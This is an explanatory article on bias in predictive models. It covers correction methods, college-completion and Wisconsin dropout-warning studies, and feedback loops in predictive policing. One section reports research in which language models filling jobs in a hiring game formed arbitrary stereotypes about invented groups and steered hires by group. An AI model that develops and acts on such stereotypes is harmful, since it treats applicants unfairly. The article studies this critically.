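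| Add a fairness constraint in training | The usual training goal leaves the groups with unequal rates | Engineers know which rates should match and can measure them reliably |
| Change the thresholds afterwards | Scores rank people well within each group, but a single cut-off gives unequal results | Engineers know each person's group and may lawfully use it |

Only the first two remedies add new information. The other four rearrange what the engineers already have, so they can't recover the true outcome when a teacher recorded it wrongly. In the health-cost case, the researchers and the manufacturer removed most of the bias by changing the label.

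Researchers usually sort the last four by whether engineers apply them before, during or after training. *FairSelect* (2026) describes a software toolkit with three methods that change the data, five that change the training and four that adjust the predictions. Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* that engineers lack consistent guidance on selecting corrections to the data.

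### How reweighting works

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. Each person's weight is

weight = the outcome's overall rate / the outcome's rate in the person's group

The completion rates below come from *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024), a study of American college students in which 56% of Black students and 72% of white students earned a degree. The overall rate of 70% is illustrative.

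| Group and outcome | Students per 100 | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, degree | 56 | 0.70/0.56 = 1.25 | 70 |
| Black, no degree | 44 | 0.30/0.44 = 0.68 | 30 |
| White, degree | 72 | 0.70/0.72 = 0.97 | 70 |
| White, no degree | 28 | 0.30/0.28 = 1.07 | 30 |

During training, a mistake about a Black student who graduated now counts 1.25 times as much as an ordinary mistake. With this weighting, both groups appear to graduate at a 70% rate, so giving everyone in one group lower scores reduces the model's training error less.

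The weights for each group still add up to 100, so a group that made up 8% of the training data still makes up 8%. Reweighting also adds no new people. By a standard approximation, 100 Black students with these weights provide about as much information as 93 unweighted ones, because some students now count more than others.

### Altering features, training and thresholds

Engineers can adjust a feature's values until each group has the same distribution. A student who scored higher than 60% of Black test-takers would then get the same adjusted score as one who scored higher than 60% of white test-takers. The model can no longer use the score to guess a student's race. But if one group had worse maths teaching and its members need extra help, the adjusted score also hides that need.

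A fairness constraint changes the goal of training. Instead of simply minimising mistakes, the procedure looks for the model with the fewest mistakes that also satisfies a condition such as

|P(predicted to fail | succeeds, A) − P(predicted to fail | succeeds, B)| ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* (epsilon) is the largest gap the engineers will accept. One common method trains a model, increases the weight of examples that would help close the gap, and repeats both steps many times. Ordinary reweighting sets the weights once, before anyone knows what mistakes the model will make.

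A college can change its thresholds without changing the model. Suppose it predicts success for students whose score is at least 50%, and this wrongly predicts failure for 19 of every 100 Black graduates and 12 of every 100 white graduates. If seven of the 19 scored between 45% and 50%, lowering the threshold to 45% for Black students would make the two rates equal. But some Black students who will not graduate also score in that range. The college would now predict success for them, and might not offer them tutoring.

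### Four corrections on a national survey

Gándara and colleagues used data on 15,244 students from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a nationally representative survey. They kept the students who had attended a four-year college and predicted which of them would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The 27 features included grades, family background and race.

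The researchers trained four types of model: decision trees, random forests (which combine many decision trees), logistic regression and support vector machines. They trained each model on data from 80% of the students, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. Accuracy was about 77% for all four types, with no significant difference between them.

The table shows the random forest's mistakes before any correction. The last column combines them with each group's completion rate.

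| Group | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | Approximate overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% | 75% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% | 76% |
| White | 12% | 65% | 73% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% | 76% |

These figures support a narrower claim than Gándara and colleagues' conclusion that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The model is right about as often for every group, but it too often predicts that Black and Hispanic graduates won't graduate, and far too often predicts that white and Asian non-graduates will. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh's (2025) summary for the Brookings Institution, gives slightly different figures for some groups, such as 61% instead of 65% for white non-graduates, but the pattern is the same.

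The researchers then tried two corrections to the data and two to the training.

| Correction | What it does | Result with random forests |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups | Barely reduced the gaps |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters features so that they reveal less about race | Reduced the gaps, especially for Black students |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Trains repeatedly under a fairness constraint | Reduced the gaps most, on all four fairness measures |
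| Meta fair classifier | Trains a second model to adjust the first one's predictions | Made error rates more equal, but not the shares predicted to succeed |

No correction removed the gaps, but methods that changed how the model was trained generally did better than those that changed the data. According to Gándara and Anahideh's summary, changing the training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. That figure should be read alongside the share of Hispanic non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed, because a model that predicted success for every Hispanic student would reduce the first error to zero.

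Gándara and colleagues didn't test changes to thresholds, arguing that such methods often give worse results and that colleges would be reluctant to alter finished predictions. But *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that adjusting predictions afterwards tended to work best. Its models learned from artificial records with noise added to protect people's privacy, which makes the data harder to correct. It therefore doesn't show what would work best on a college's real records, but Gándara and colleagues' results don't rule out threshold changes either.

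### An unexplained gain in accuracy

Three of the corrections lowered accuracy by only 1% to 2%, but the meta fair classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points. Accuracy started at about 77%, so the classifier would have brought it to roughly 87% to 94%.

A fairness constraint can't make a model fit its training data better than the best unconstrained model of the same type, because it only removes options. It can improve predictions for new students a little by stopping the model from learning coincidences in the training data. A gain of 10 points or more is hard to explain that way, and the article doesn't account for it. The second model may have been a better type of model for this data, or information about the test students' outcomes may have leaked into the training. An engineer could check the first possibility by training the same classifier without its fairness constraint. Until someone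 reproduces the gain, it is poor evidence that making a model fairer also makes it much more accurate.

### Whether too few examples caused the gaps

Because reweighting barely helped, Gándara and colleagues infer that a shortage of successful students from disadvantaged groups was not a key source of the bias. The result doesn't establish this, because reweighting adds no new students to the data and so can't correct the errors that come from having too few.

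The software also accepted only two groups, so the researchers had to combine Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one. If 60% of the combined group graduated, a Black graduate would get a weight of 1.17 instead of 1.25. The weighted graduation rate for Black students would rise from 56% to 66%, short of the overall 70%, while the rate for Hispanic students would exceed 70%. Reweighting worked better with logistic regression and support vector machines than with random forests.

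In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) tested the effect of representation more directly. They built models for Virginia's community colleges that predicted whether students would complete a course or a degree, then trained another version on a sample in which Black students were over-represented. They found no evidence that under-representation contributed much to the bias. But they trained their course model on 4.4 million records, so even a small minority had plenty of examples. Gándara said in Tech & Learning's *Colleges Are Using AI To Predict Student Success* that colleges typically use smaller datasets about their own students, where a shortage of examples is more likely.

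Bird and colleagues found a different cause, which was that the models had less information about Black students because they tended to have shorter enrolment histories. The bias was more than twice as large among first-time students, for whom the colleges had no record of earlier courses or grades. More records of the same kind would not help with this, but more information about each new student might.

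### What happens to students with incomplete records

The main results in *Inside the Black Box* leave out every student with missing data. An earlier study of the same survey by two of the same researchers shows how much this can matter. The counts below come from that study, *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021). It used a different list of features, so *Inside the Black Box* would have excluded a different number of students.

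| Group | All students | Students with complete records | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 566 | 94 | 17% |
| Multiracial | 237 | 41 | 17% |
| Asian | 617 | 121 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 451 | 92 | 20% |
| White | 3,650 | 887 | 24% |
| Total | 5,521 | 1,235 | 22% |

Deleting incomplete records removed more than three quarters of the students and raised the white share from 66% to 72%. It left 19 Black students in the test set instead of 114. Deletion can therefore turn a nationally representative survey into an unrepresentative training set before an engineer chooses a model.

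The alternative is imputation, which means filling each gap with an estimate. Anahideh and colleagues tried three versions: using the average of the known values, combining several plausible estimates, and copying from similar students. All three made the predictions more accurate but widened the average gap in predicted success for Black and Hispanic students. The gaps also varied less from one random split to the next. The choice of version made little difference.

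The wider gaps don't prove that imputation made the models less fair, because the study tested the two approaches on different students. Deletion may have hidden a problem by removing the students for whom the predictions were worst. Researchers could measure the effect of imputation by training one model on complete records and another on imputed ones, then testing both on the same students. The published version of the study, *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success* (2024), warns that ignoring missing data can itself create disparities for minority groups.

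### When a correction takes help from students who need it

Bird and colleagues also found that the direction of the bias depended on how they measured it. Measured by error rates, their models underestimated Black students' chances of success, as in the national survey. But when they compared Black and white students with the same low score, the Black students were less likely to succeed. If a college tutored everyone below a cut-off score, some white students would get help while Black students at higher risk went without.

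Suppose that, among students given a 40% chance of success, 42% of white students and 36% of Black students succeed. An engineer who wants fewer wrong predictions of failure for Black students might raise their scores by five points. Some of them would then score too high to qualify for tutoring, although they were at greater risk of failing than white students who still qualified. The same correction could be reasonable in admissions.

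The amount of bias also depended on the cut-off. In the model that predicted degrees, the bias was nearly four times as large when the college targeted the lowest-scoring tenth of students as when it targeted the lower half. Engineers should therefore test a correction at the cut-off the college will use.

### Whether one group gains at another's expense

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight corrections on data about income, reoffending, credit, bank customers and healthcare. They compared an advantaged group with a disadvantaged one, such as men with women, in 32 tasks. Each task combined a dataset, a characteristic such as sex, and a type of model.

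Across all eight corrections, the disadvantaged group received significantly more favourable predictions in 64% of the comparisons and fewer in 3%. The advantaged group received fewer in 52% and more in 7%. Earlier studies of image and language models had found that corrections often made predictions worse for both groups.

Reweighting had a clear effect here, unlike in the college study. These are its averages over the 32 tasks.

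| | Advantaged group, before and after | Disadvantaged group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: share given a favourable prediction | 48.9% → 44.6% | 34.8% → 38.5% |
| People who had the good outcome: share given a favourable prediction | 70.4% → 64.6% | 60.5% → 66.1% |
| People who did not: share given a favourable prediction | 33.4% → 29.1% | 22.9% → 26.7% |

The gap in favourable predictions fell from 14 points to 6. Some of the favourable predictions that the advantaged group lost had been mistakes (last row), but people who deserved favourable predictions lost them too.

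Chen and colleagues then applied one of the best-performing corrections only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. The disadvantaged group did as well as before in almost every task, and the advantaged group no longer lost anything. Accuracy was about the same as when they corrected both groups, but the gap between the groups was larger because the advantaged group kept its original advantage.

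This approach works only if the number of favourable decisions can grow. Correcting one group raised the overall share of favourable predictions by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for correcting both. For a college with 10,000 applicants, that would be 330 extra offers instead of 230. If the college has a fixed number of places, each extra offer means one fewer for other applicants. This limit doesn't apply to a warning that prompts an adviser to email a student, because advisers can easily send more emails.

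### Ordinary data preparation as an alternative

Engineers already fill in missing values, balance their data and select features for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight such practices also reduce bias. They trained a random forest on each of five datasets, first with none of the practices and then with one at a time, and compared the results on three fairness measures.

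The practices improved all three measures on credit data, two on bank marketing data, and one each on reoffending and crime data. They produced no significant improvement on income data. Filling in missing values and oversampling often caused little loss of accuracy, but no practice worked in every case.

Parziale and colleagues compared costs and benefits with a ratio:

cost-effectiveness = performance lost / fairness gained

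Oversampling had a ratio of 0.31 on the crime data, so it lost 0.31 units of performance for each unit of fairness it gained. The ratio is negative when a practice improves both performance and fairness, but also when it worsens both. Parziale and colleagues recommend practices with small negative ratios, so an engineer should check the changes in performance and fairness separately before following this advice.

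They didn't compare these practices with specialised corrections on the same tasks. In *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs*, Voria, Di Matteo and colleagues (2024) planned such a comparison, using software that would search for the best combination of ordinary steps. For now, the main reasons to use ordinary preparation are that engineers know how to do it and can easily test whether it helps.

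### What correction costs in accuracy

These methods reduced accuracy only slightly in the college study, though a common objection to them is that a fairer model must be less accurate. A drop from 77% to 75%, for example, means 20 more mistakes per 1,000 students. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which students the new mistakes affect and how the college uses the predictions.

Accuracy can fall further when engineers force equality crudely. Chen and colleagues also tried setting a separate cut-off for the disadvantaged group so that both groups received favourable predictions at the same rate. This method was less accurate than their main correction in 24 of the 32 tasks and more accurate in none.

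When Bird and colleagues included race in their course-completion model or built a separate model for each race, the bias fell with no meaningful loss of performance. The same changes had the opposite effect in their degree-completion model, although both models used records from the same colleges. An engineer can't assume that a correction that works in one model will work in another, even at the same institution.

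All these figures count a prediction as correct if it matches the recorded outcome. That is reasonable for degrees, which colleges record reliably. But if staff recorded the outcome unevenly, as in the school discipline example, an apparent loss of accuracy may be an improvement.

### Documenting the data

Engineers need to know how a dataset was made to choose a remedy that fits the cause of the bias. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard document, called a datasheet, in which the makers of a dataset explain why they collected it, whom it covers, how they obtained and cleaned the records, and which uses it suits. Sony AI published a datasheet with its collection of face images.

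A datasheet for student records should record who assigned each label, what each code means and how many students each stage of cleaning removed from each group. A reader who sees only that a survey covered 15,244 people might assume that the model was trained on all of them. A table of who remained after cleaning would prevent that mistake and show whether engineers should collect more data or recover incomplete records.

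Documentation is useful in practice. Anahideh and colleagues used the survey's official guide to identify the codes for missing answers. But people can easily overlook such a guide, as most applicants did in Ferman and Finamor's experiment. Leaving missing values blank, or having the software reject impossible scores, would protect even engineers who don't read the documentation.

A survey by Paquette and colleagues showed that many education researchers leave out basic demographic information. Better reporting would make faults easier to find, but that doesn't prove it leads to fairer models. Researchers could test whether it does by giving two groups of engineers the same flawed dataset, with a datasheet for only one group, and comparing the models they build.

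## What happens to inequality once the model is in use

A wrong prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. If a school's model flags a student as likely to drop out, a counsellor may arrange tutoring, or teachers may stop expecting much of her. A model that wrongly flags more students from poor families could therefore narrow the gap between rich and poor students at a school that offers tutoring, and widen it at a school where teachers expect less of flagged students.

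### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

About 90% of students in Wisconsin's public high schools graduate on time, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for white students and 75% for Black students. In 2012 the state launched its Dropout Early Warning System, partly to reduce such gaps. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the system gave each student a score from 0 to 100, their estimated chance of finishing high school within four years. It used attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results from the previous year, along with the student's school and demographic details. The system labeled a student high-risk if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5.

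School staff could see the scores on a state website, and counsellors mainly used them to decide which new high-school students to look at first. The state advised schools to start with the high-risk group but did not require it. About two thirds of districts logged on at least once a year.

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) drew attention to the system's errors. The state's own 2021 analysis had found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

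*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their later records. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The system ranked students fairly well, but most of the students it labeled high-risk still graduated on time.

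The scores were too low for everyone, but especially for white students. White students with a score of about 35 and non-white students with a score of about 60 both graduated about 80% of the time. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach a white student before a non-white student with the same risk of not graduating.

This and the finding about false alarms can both be true, as they were at the Virginia community colleges that Bird and colleagues studied. If Black students have lower scores on average, more Black graduates will fall below the cut-off, even if the scores understate Black students' risk relative to white students'.

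### Whether the warnings changed who graduated

Students labelled high-risk were less likely to graduate to begin with, so comparing them with other students can't show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared students just below the cut-off for the label with those just above it. These students were almost identical apart from the label, so any sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off probably came from what schools did about the label.

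Among 1,888 students near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect or even slightly lowered the chance of graduating. The same estimate would have been statistically significant with about twice as many students. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

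The comparison covers only students near a cut-off, and it can't detect help that schools gave to students on both sides of it. Earlier trials were not much more encouraging. One randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to use an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

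How false alarms affect inequality depends on how the high-risk label affects students. Suppose group A has a lower graduation rate than group B, and the label goes to 25% of students in group A and 5% in group B. If group A makes up 30% of students, 11% of all students get the label, which matches Wisconsin's figure. The table shows three possible effects of the label, each applied to everyone who gets it.

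| Effect of the label on the chance of graduating | Change in group A's rate | Change in group B's rate | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | −0.5 | −0.1 | Widens by 0.4 points |
| +5 points | +1.25 | +0.25 | Narrows by 1 point |
| +12 points | +3 | +0.6 | Narrows by 2.4 points |

A system that raises more false alarms about a disadvantaged group can therefore narrow the gap, if the label brings useful help. But even the most optimistic estimate of the effect is small compared with Wisconsin's 19-point gap between Black and white students. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect differed between groups of students, and they consider it unclear whether the system made existing inequalities worse.

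### Targeting schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as size, spending and average test scores. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school and district model rated most at risk.

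Both groups had plenty of room for improvement, so help that raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce about as many extra graduates in either group. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, and giving this help to 11% of them would mean about 360 more graduates a year. The comparison assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which the researchers did not test.

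Targeting schools also allows remedies that can't be assigned to individual students based on their scores, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. More than two thirds of the students at these schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Extra money for these schools would reach many of the students at risk without labelling any of them, but struggling students at successful schools would get lower priority. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, so it may not hold in a place like New York City.

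Wisconsin no longer uses the system. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was pausing the system to explore tools that better met schools' needs, and that scores would be unavailable from 12 October 2023. In August 2026 the department still described the system's future on its website as under evaluation.

The state's graduation rate has since reached a record high, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026). But students who graduated on time in 2025 had started high school in 2021, when counsellors could still see the scores, so the record doesn't show that schools do better without them. The first students to start high school entirely without scores will graduate in 2028.

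### How a feedback loop works

A model's decisions can also affect the data that engineers use to train its next version. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. The loop has four steps:

1. The software finds more recorded crime in one district and recommends more patrols there.
2. Officers on those patrols notice offences that they would have missed elsewhere.
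3. They record the offences, so the district's total rises faster.
4. The software uses the new records to make its next recommendation.

The initial difference can arise without prejudice. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how fairness changes over time, points out that a brief rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction could start the loop.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea with drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two mainly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups'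 estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac simulated targeted patrols finding 20% more crime, the algorithm estimated an increasingly high probability that crime was concentrated in the areas it had already chosen.

The 20% was an assumption, and the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions for police (The Markup, 2021). HRDAG, the research group behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates. Even if the first records were representative, targeted patrols would make later ones unrepresentative.

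### Two districts with the same amount of crime

The loop's effect depends on how the police use the records. Suppose one officer visits one of two districts each day and finds a crime on half of the visits to each. District A starts with 60 recorded crimes and district B with 40, because police used to patrol A more. These are the average results under three rules.

| Where the officer goes | Records in A and B after 100 days | Records in A and B after 1,000 days | A's final share of records |
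|---|---|---|---|
| To each district in proportion to its records | 90 and 60 | 360 and 240 | 60% |
| Always to the district with more records | 110 and 40 | 560 and 40 | 93% |
| To each district equally often | 85 and 65 | 310 and 290 | 52% |

The inequality can persist, grow or fade, even with the same starting records and the same crime. After 1,000 days of the proportional rule, most of the 600 records exist because of where the officer went, but an engineer who checked them might take them as strong evidence that A has more crime.

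Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that, under the proportional rule, when crime is equal, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records. With 60 and 40 records, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. With only 6 and 4, it could easily settle anywhere from 30% to 86%, so a few chance events can determine where police go for years.

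Suppose instead that crime differs slightly, and officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. At first, B gains 11 records for every 10 in A, which brings B more patrols and therefore still more records. Ensign and colleagues proved that the proportional rule will eventually send every patrol to B.

The gap in patrols between two districts can take a very long time to widen. If districts A and B both started with 50 crime records and chance played no part, police would have to record about 150,000 crimes before B got twice as many patrols as A. The gap widens faster when the software discards old records, because new differences then count for more. In a simulation using estimated drug use in two Oakland districts, each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, and the district with 56.7% of the crime ended up with all the patrols.

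### What breaks the loop

The simplest remedy is to use records that don't depend on where the police go, such as burglaries reported by residents. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the loop weakened but did not disappear. For the two Oakland districts, their formula gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. But they assume residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, while Lum and Isaac point out that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police.

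Engineers can also correct for the number of patrols. Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover, with a larger share discarded in districts that officers visit often. In the example with equal crime, 100 days of patrols produce 30 discoveries in A and 20 in B. An engineer who keeps 40% of A's and 60% of B's will add 12 records to each, and A's share will gradually fall to half. In simulations, this correction led both the simple model and PredPol's algorithm towards the true crime rates, without any change to the software.

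The correction can't fix unequal enforcement. If officers in A arrest people for offences that officers in B ignore, each visit to A will still produce more records than a visit to B. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, and acknowledge that their solution might fail otherwise.

A simulation of Baltimore shows that the results also vary by city. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), feedback loops concentrated patrols in certain areas, as in Oakland, but the bias was not specifically against Black neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime. But its bias grew faster in most scenarios, so a short trial could favour a system that does worse in the long run.

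### Retraining on a model's own results

Feedback loops don't always make a prediction come true. Wisconsin retrained its models every year on the five most recent groups of students with known graduation results. Some of those students had already received scores and may also have received help.

Suppose students with a certain pattern of grades and absences have a 75% chance of graduating, or 80% with tutoring. The model gives them a score of 75, schools tutor them, and 80% graduate. The retrained model gives similar students a score of 80. If schools tutor only students who score below the state's cut-off of 78.5 and ignore the margin of error, these later students will get no tutoring and have a 75% chance of graduating. Engineers can avoid this by recording who received help and predicting each student's chance of graduating without it.

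In admissions, selective labels can make a mistake last longer because the college never finds out that an applicant it rejected on the model's prediction would have succeeded. Bias reversal can raise a group's predictions instead of lowering them, but it doesn't correct them.

The mistake becomes self-confirming if engineers fill in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions. Suppose a model gives a group a 50% chance of success when the truth is 60%. If a share *f* of the new training labels are real outcomes from a random sample of the group, and the rest are the model's predictions, then

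new error = (1 − *f*) × old error

If none of the labels are real outcomes, the error stays at 10 points however often engineers retrain the model. If 20% are real, it falls to 8 points after one round and about 3 after five. A college could get real outcomes by admitting a few randomly chosen applicants the model would reject.

Language models may have a similar problem, because text they write ends up on the web and in later training data. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) predicts that this will carry today's social biases into future models. The study measured bias in existing models but did not retrain any on their own text, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be.

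### Stereotypes that models form from their own results

Language models can also develop a new bias during a task, without retraining. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, had models fill 40 vacancies in a fictional city. For each job, such as doctor or janitor, the model chose one applicant from four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki) and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. The models were not told that every applicant had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

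Suppose the model hires a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds. It picks another Tufa for a similar job, probably with the same result, and soon picks Tufas by default. It therefore gets no evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. If an early hire fails by chance, the model may avoid that group for similar jobs. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had already described how people can form false stereotypes in this way.

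To measure the result, Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four types and calculated

stratification = 2 − average of *H* over the four groups, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's hires in each type of job. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly across the four types, and 2 if each group's hires are all in one type.

| Who chose | Stratification |
|---|---|
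| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice doesn't score 0, because 40 hires are too few to spread perfectly evenly. The paper lists 16 models, while Yildirim (2026) counts 15 in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, a Gizmodo report on the version published in July 2026. Within each model family, newer and larger models separated the groups more, although they usually do better on standard bias tests. Those tests use isolated questions, so they can't detect a stereotype that forms over 40 decisions.

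The experiment shows that a model can be biased without prejudiced training data. The groups were invented, so the training text contained no history of discrimination against them. The job assignments also varied from run to run about as much as they did between people. If the names had sounded suitable for certain jobs, the assignments would have been similar every time, so the variation suggests that each stereotype came from the early results of that run. The models may still have learned in training to generalise from a group label, but training did not determine which group would be disadvantaged.

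The scores in the game wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Since everyone was equally likely to succeed, a model that gave all the doctors' jobs to Tufas filled as many posts successfully as one that chose at random. In another version, each group was best at one type of job. After 40 hires, the two models tested could name the best group only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and doubling the number of hires didn't help.

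Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. A bonus for variety worked best. It gave 1 point for the first hire from a group in a type of job, half a point for the next, a third of a point for the one after that, and so on. With this bonus, almost all the models separated the groups less than random choice did. Wu and colleagues caution that if groups differ in success, for instance because of education, enforcing variety could lead to fewer successful hires.

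Real employers also know much more about applicants than which group they belong to. In a version of the experiment about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education cut the index by an average of 0.70. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not how large its effect would be in a company that reads full CVs. The models tested are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, though the trend within each model family gives no reason to assume that newer models avoid the problem.

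The damage would also depend on whether employers share the model's memory. If a thousand employers each started afresh, their models would form different stereotypes, and a Weki rejected by one employer might do well at another. If they all used one system with a shared memory, the same chance early results would count against Wekis everywhere. Stanford HAI reported that applicants can already face rejection from every employer that uses the same vendor.

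### Models compared with people

A biased model could still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Some studies have found models to be less biased than people, while others have found them to be more biased, and the details of each model's design help explain the difference.

Of the CV-screening models that Li, Raymond and Bergman tested, the standard ones reduced diversity compared with the firm's existing practice, while the one that gave extra credit to applicants whose quality was uncertain increased it. Both kinds drew on the same firm's applicants, so the difference came from the engineers' decision to explore. The variety bonus in the hiring game worked similarly, since it rewarded the models for trying groups they would otherwise have ignored.

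The model's goal and what it is compared with also matter. People playing the hiring game separated the groups less than the leading models did, but more than random choice would have. In the Baltimore simulation, predictive policing looked fair compared with hotspot policing, which is itself a crude rule, and which of the two looked fairer could change with the length of the simulation. Neither comparison shows how a model would compare with a careful person who had good information.

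People and models usually make decisions together. Human reviewers may not catch a model's mistakes, though employers often rely on them to do so. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with advice from a simulated language model, and their choices mirrored its bias. Doctors also did little to correct the health-cost algorithm, although they had more information about each patient than it did. Employers should therefore test the decisions people make with a model's advice and compare them with decisions made without it.

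### What evidence "perpetuate" requires

A model can make unequal errors without perpetuating inequality, since people may ignore its predictions or use them to help the group it underrates. To show that it perpetuates inequality, researchers need to know how large the gap between groups would have been without the model. They also have to follow people long enough to see whether the gap lasts, and rule out other causes, such as a recession or a change in school funding. To show that a feedback loop is responsible, they must also trace the model's decisions into the records that later versions learn from.

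Very little research in education meets this standard. Most of the studies of college success and essay scoring compare predictions with outcomes or human grades at one point in time. They can show that a model is wrong more often about one group, but not what happened to students because a school used it. The trials of early warning systems had a proper comparison but lasted only one or two years, which is too short to follow a middle-school student to graduation.

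The Wisconsin evaluation comes closest, because it followed students to graduation and estimated the effect of a label. But it compared students with different labels in a state that already used the system, so it can't show how large the racial gap would have been without the system. Its estimate is also too uncertain to show whether the programme is useful.

A state could find out how a warning system affects inequality by introducing it in randomly chosen districts and following students in all the state's districts until they finish school. It would need to record which students the system flagged, what help they received and how graduation rates changed in each group. Closely reviewing a random sample of unflagged students would also show whom the system had missed and provide some outcomes for training the next model that did not depend on the last one's predictions.
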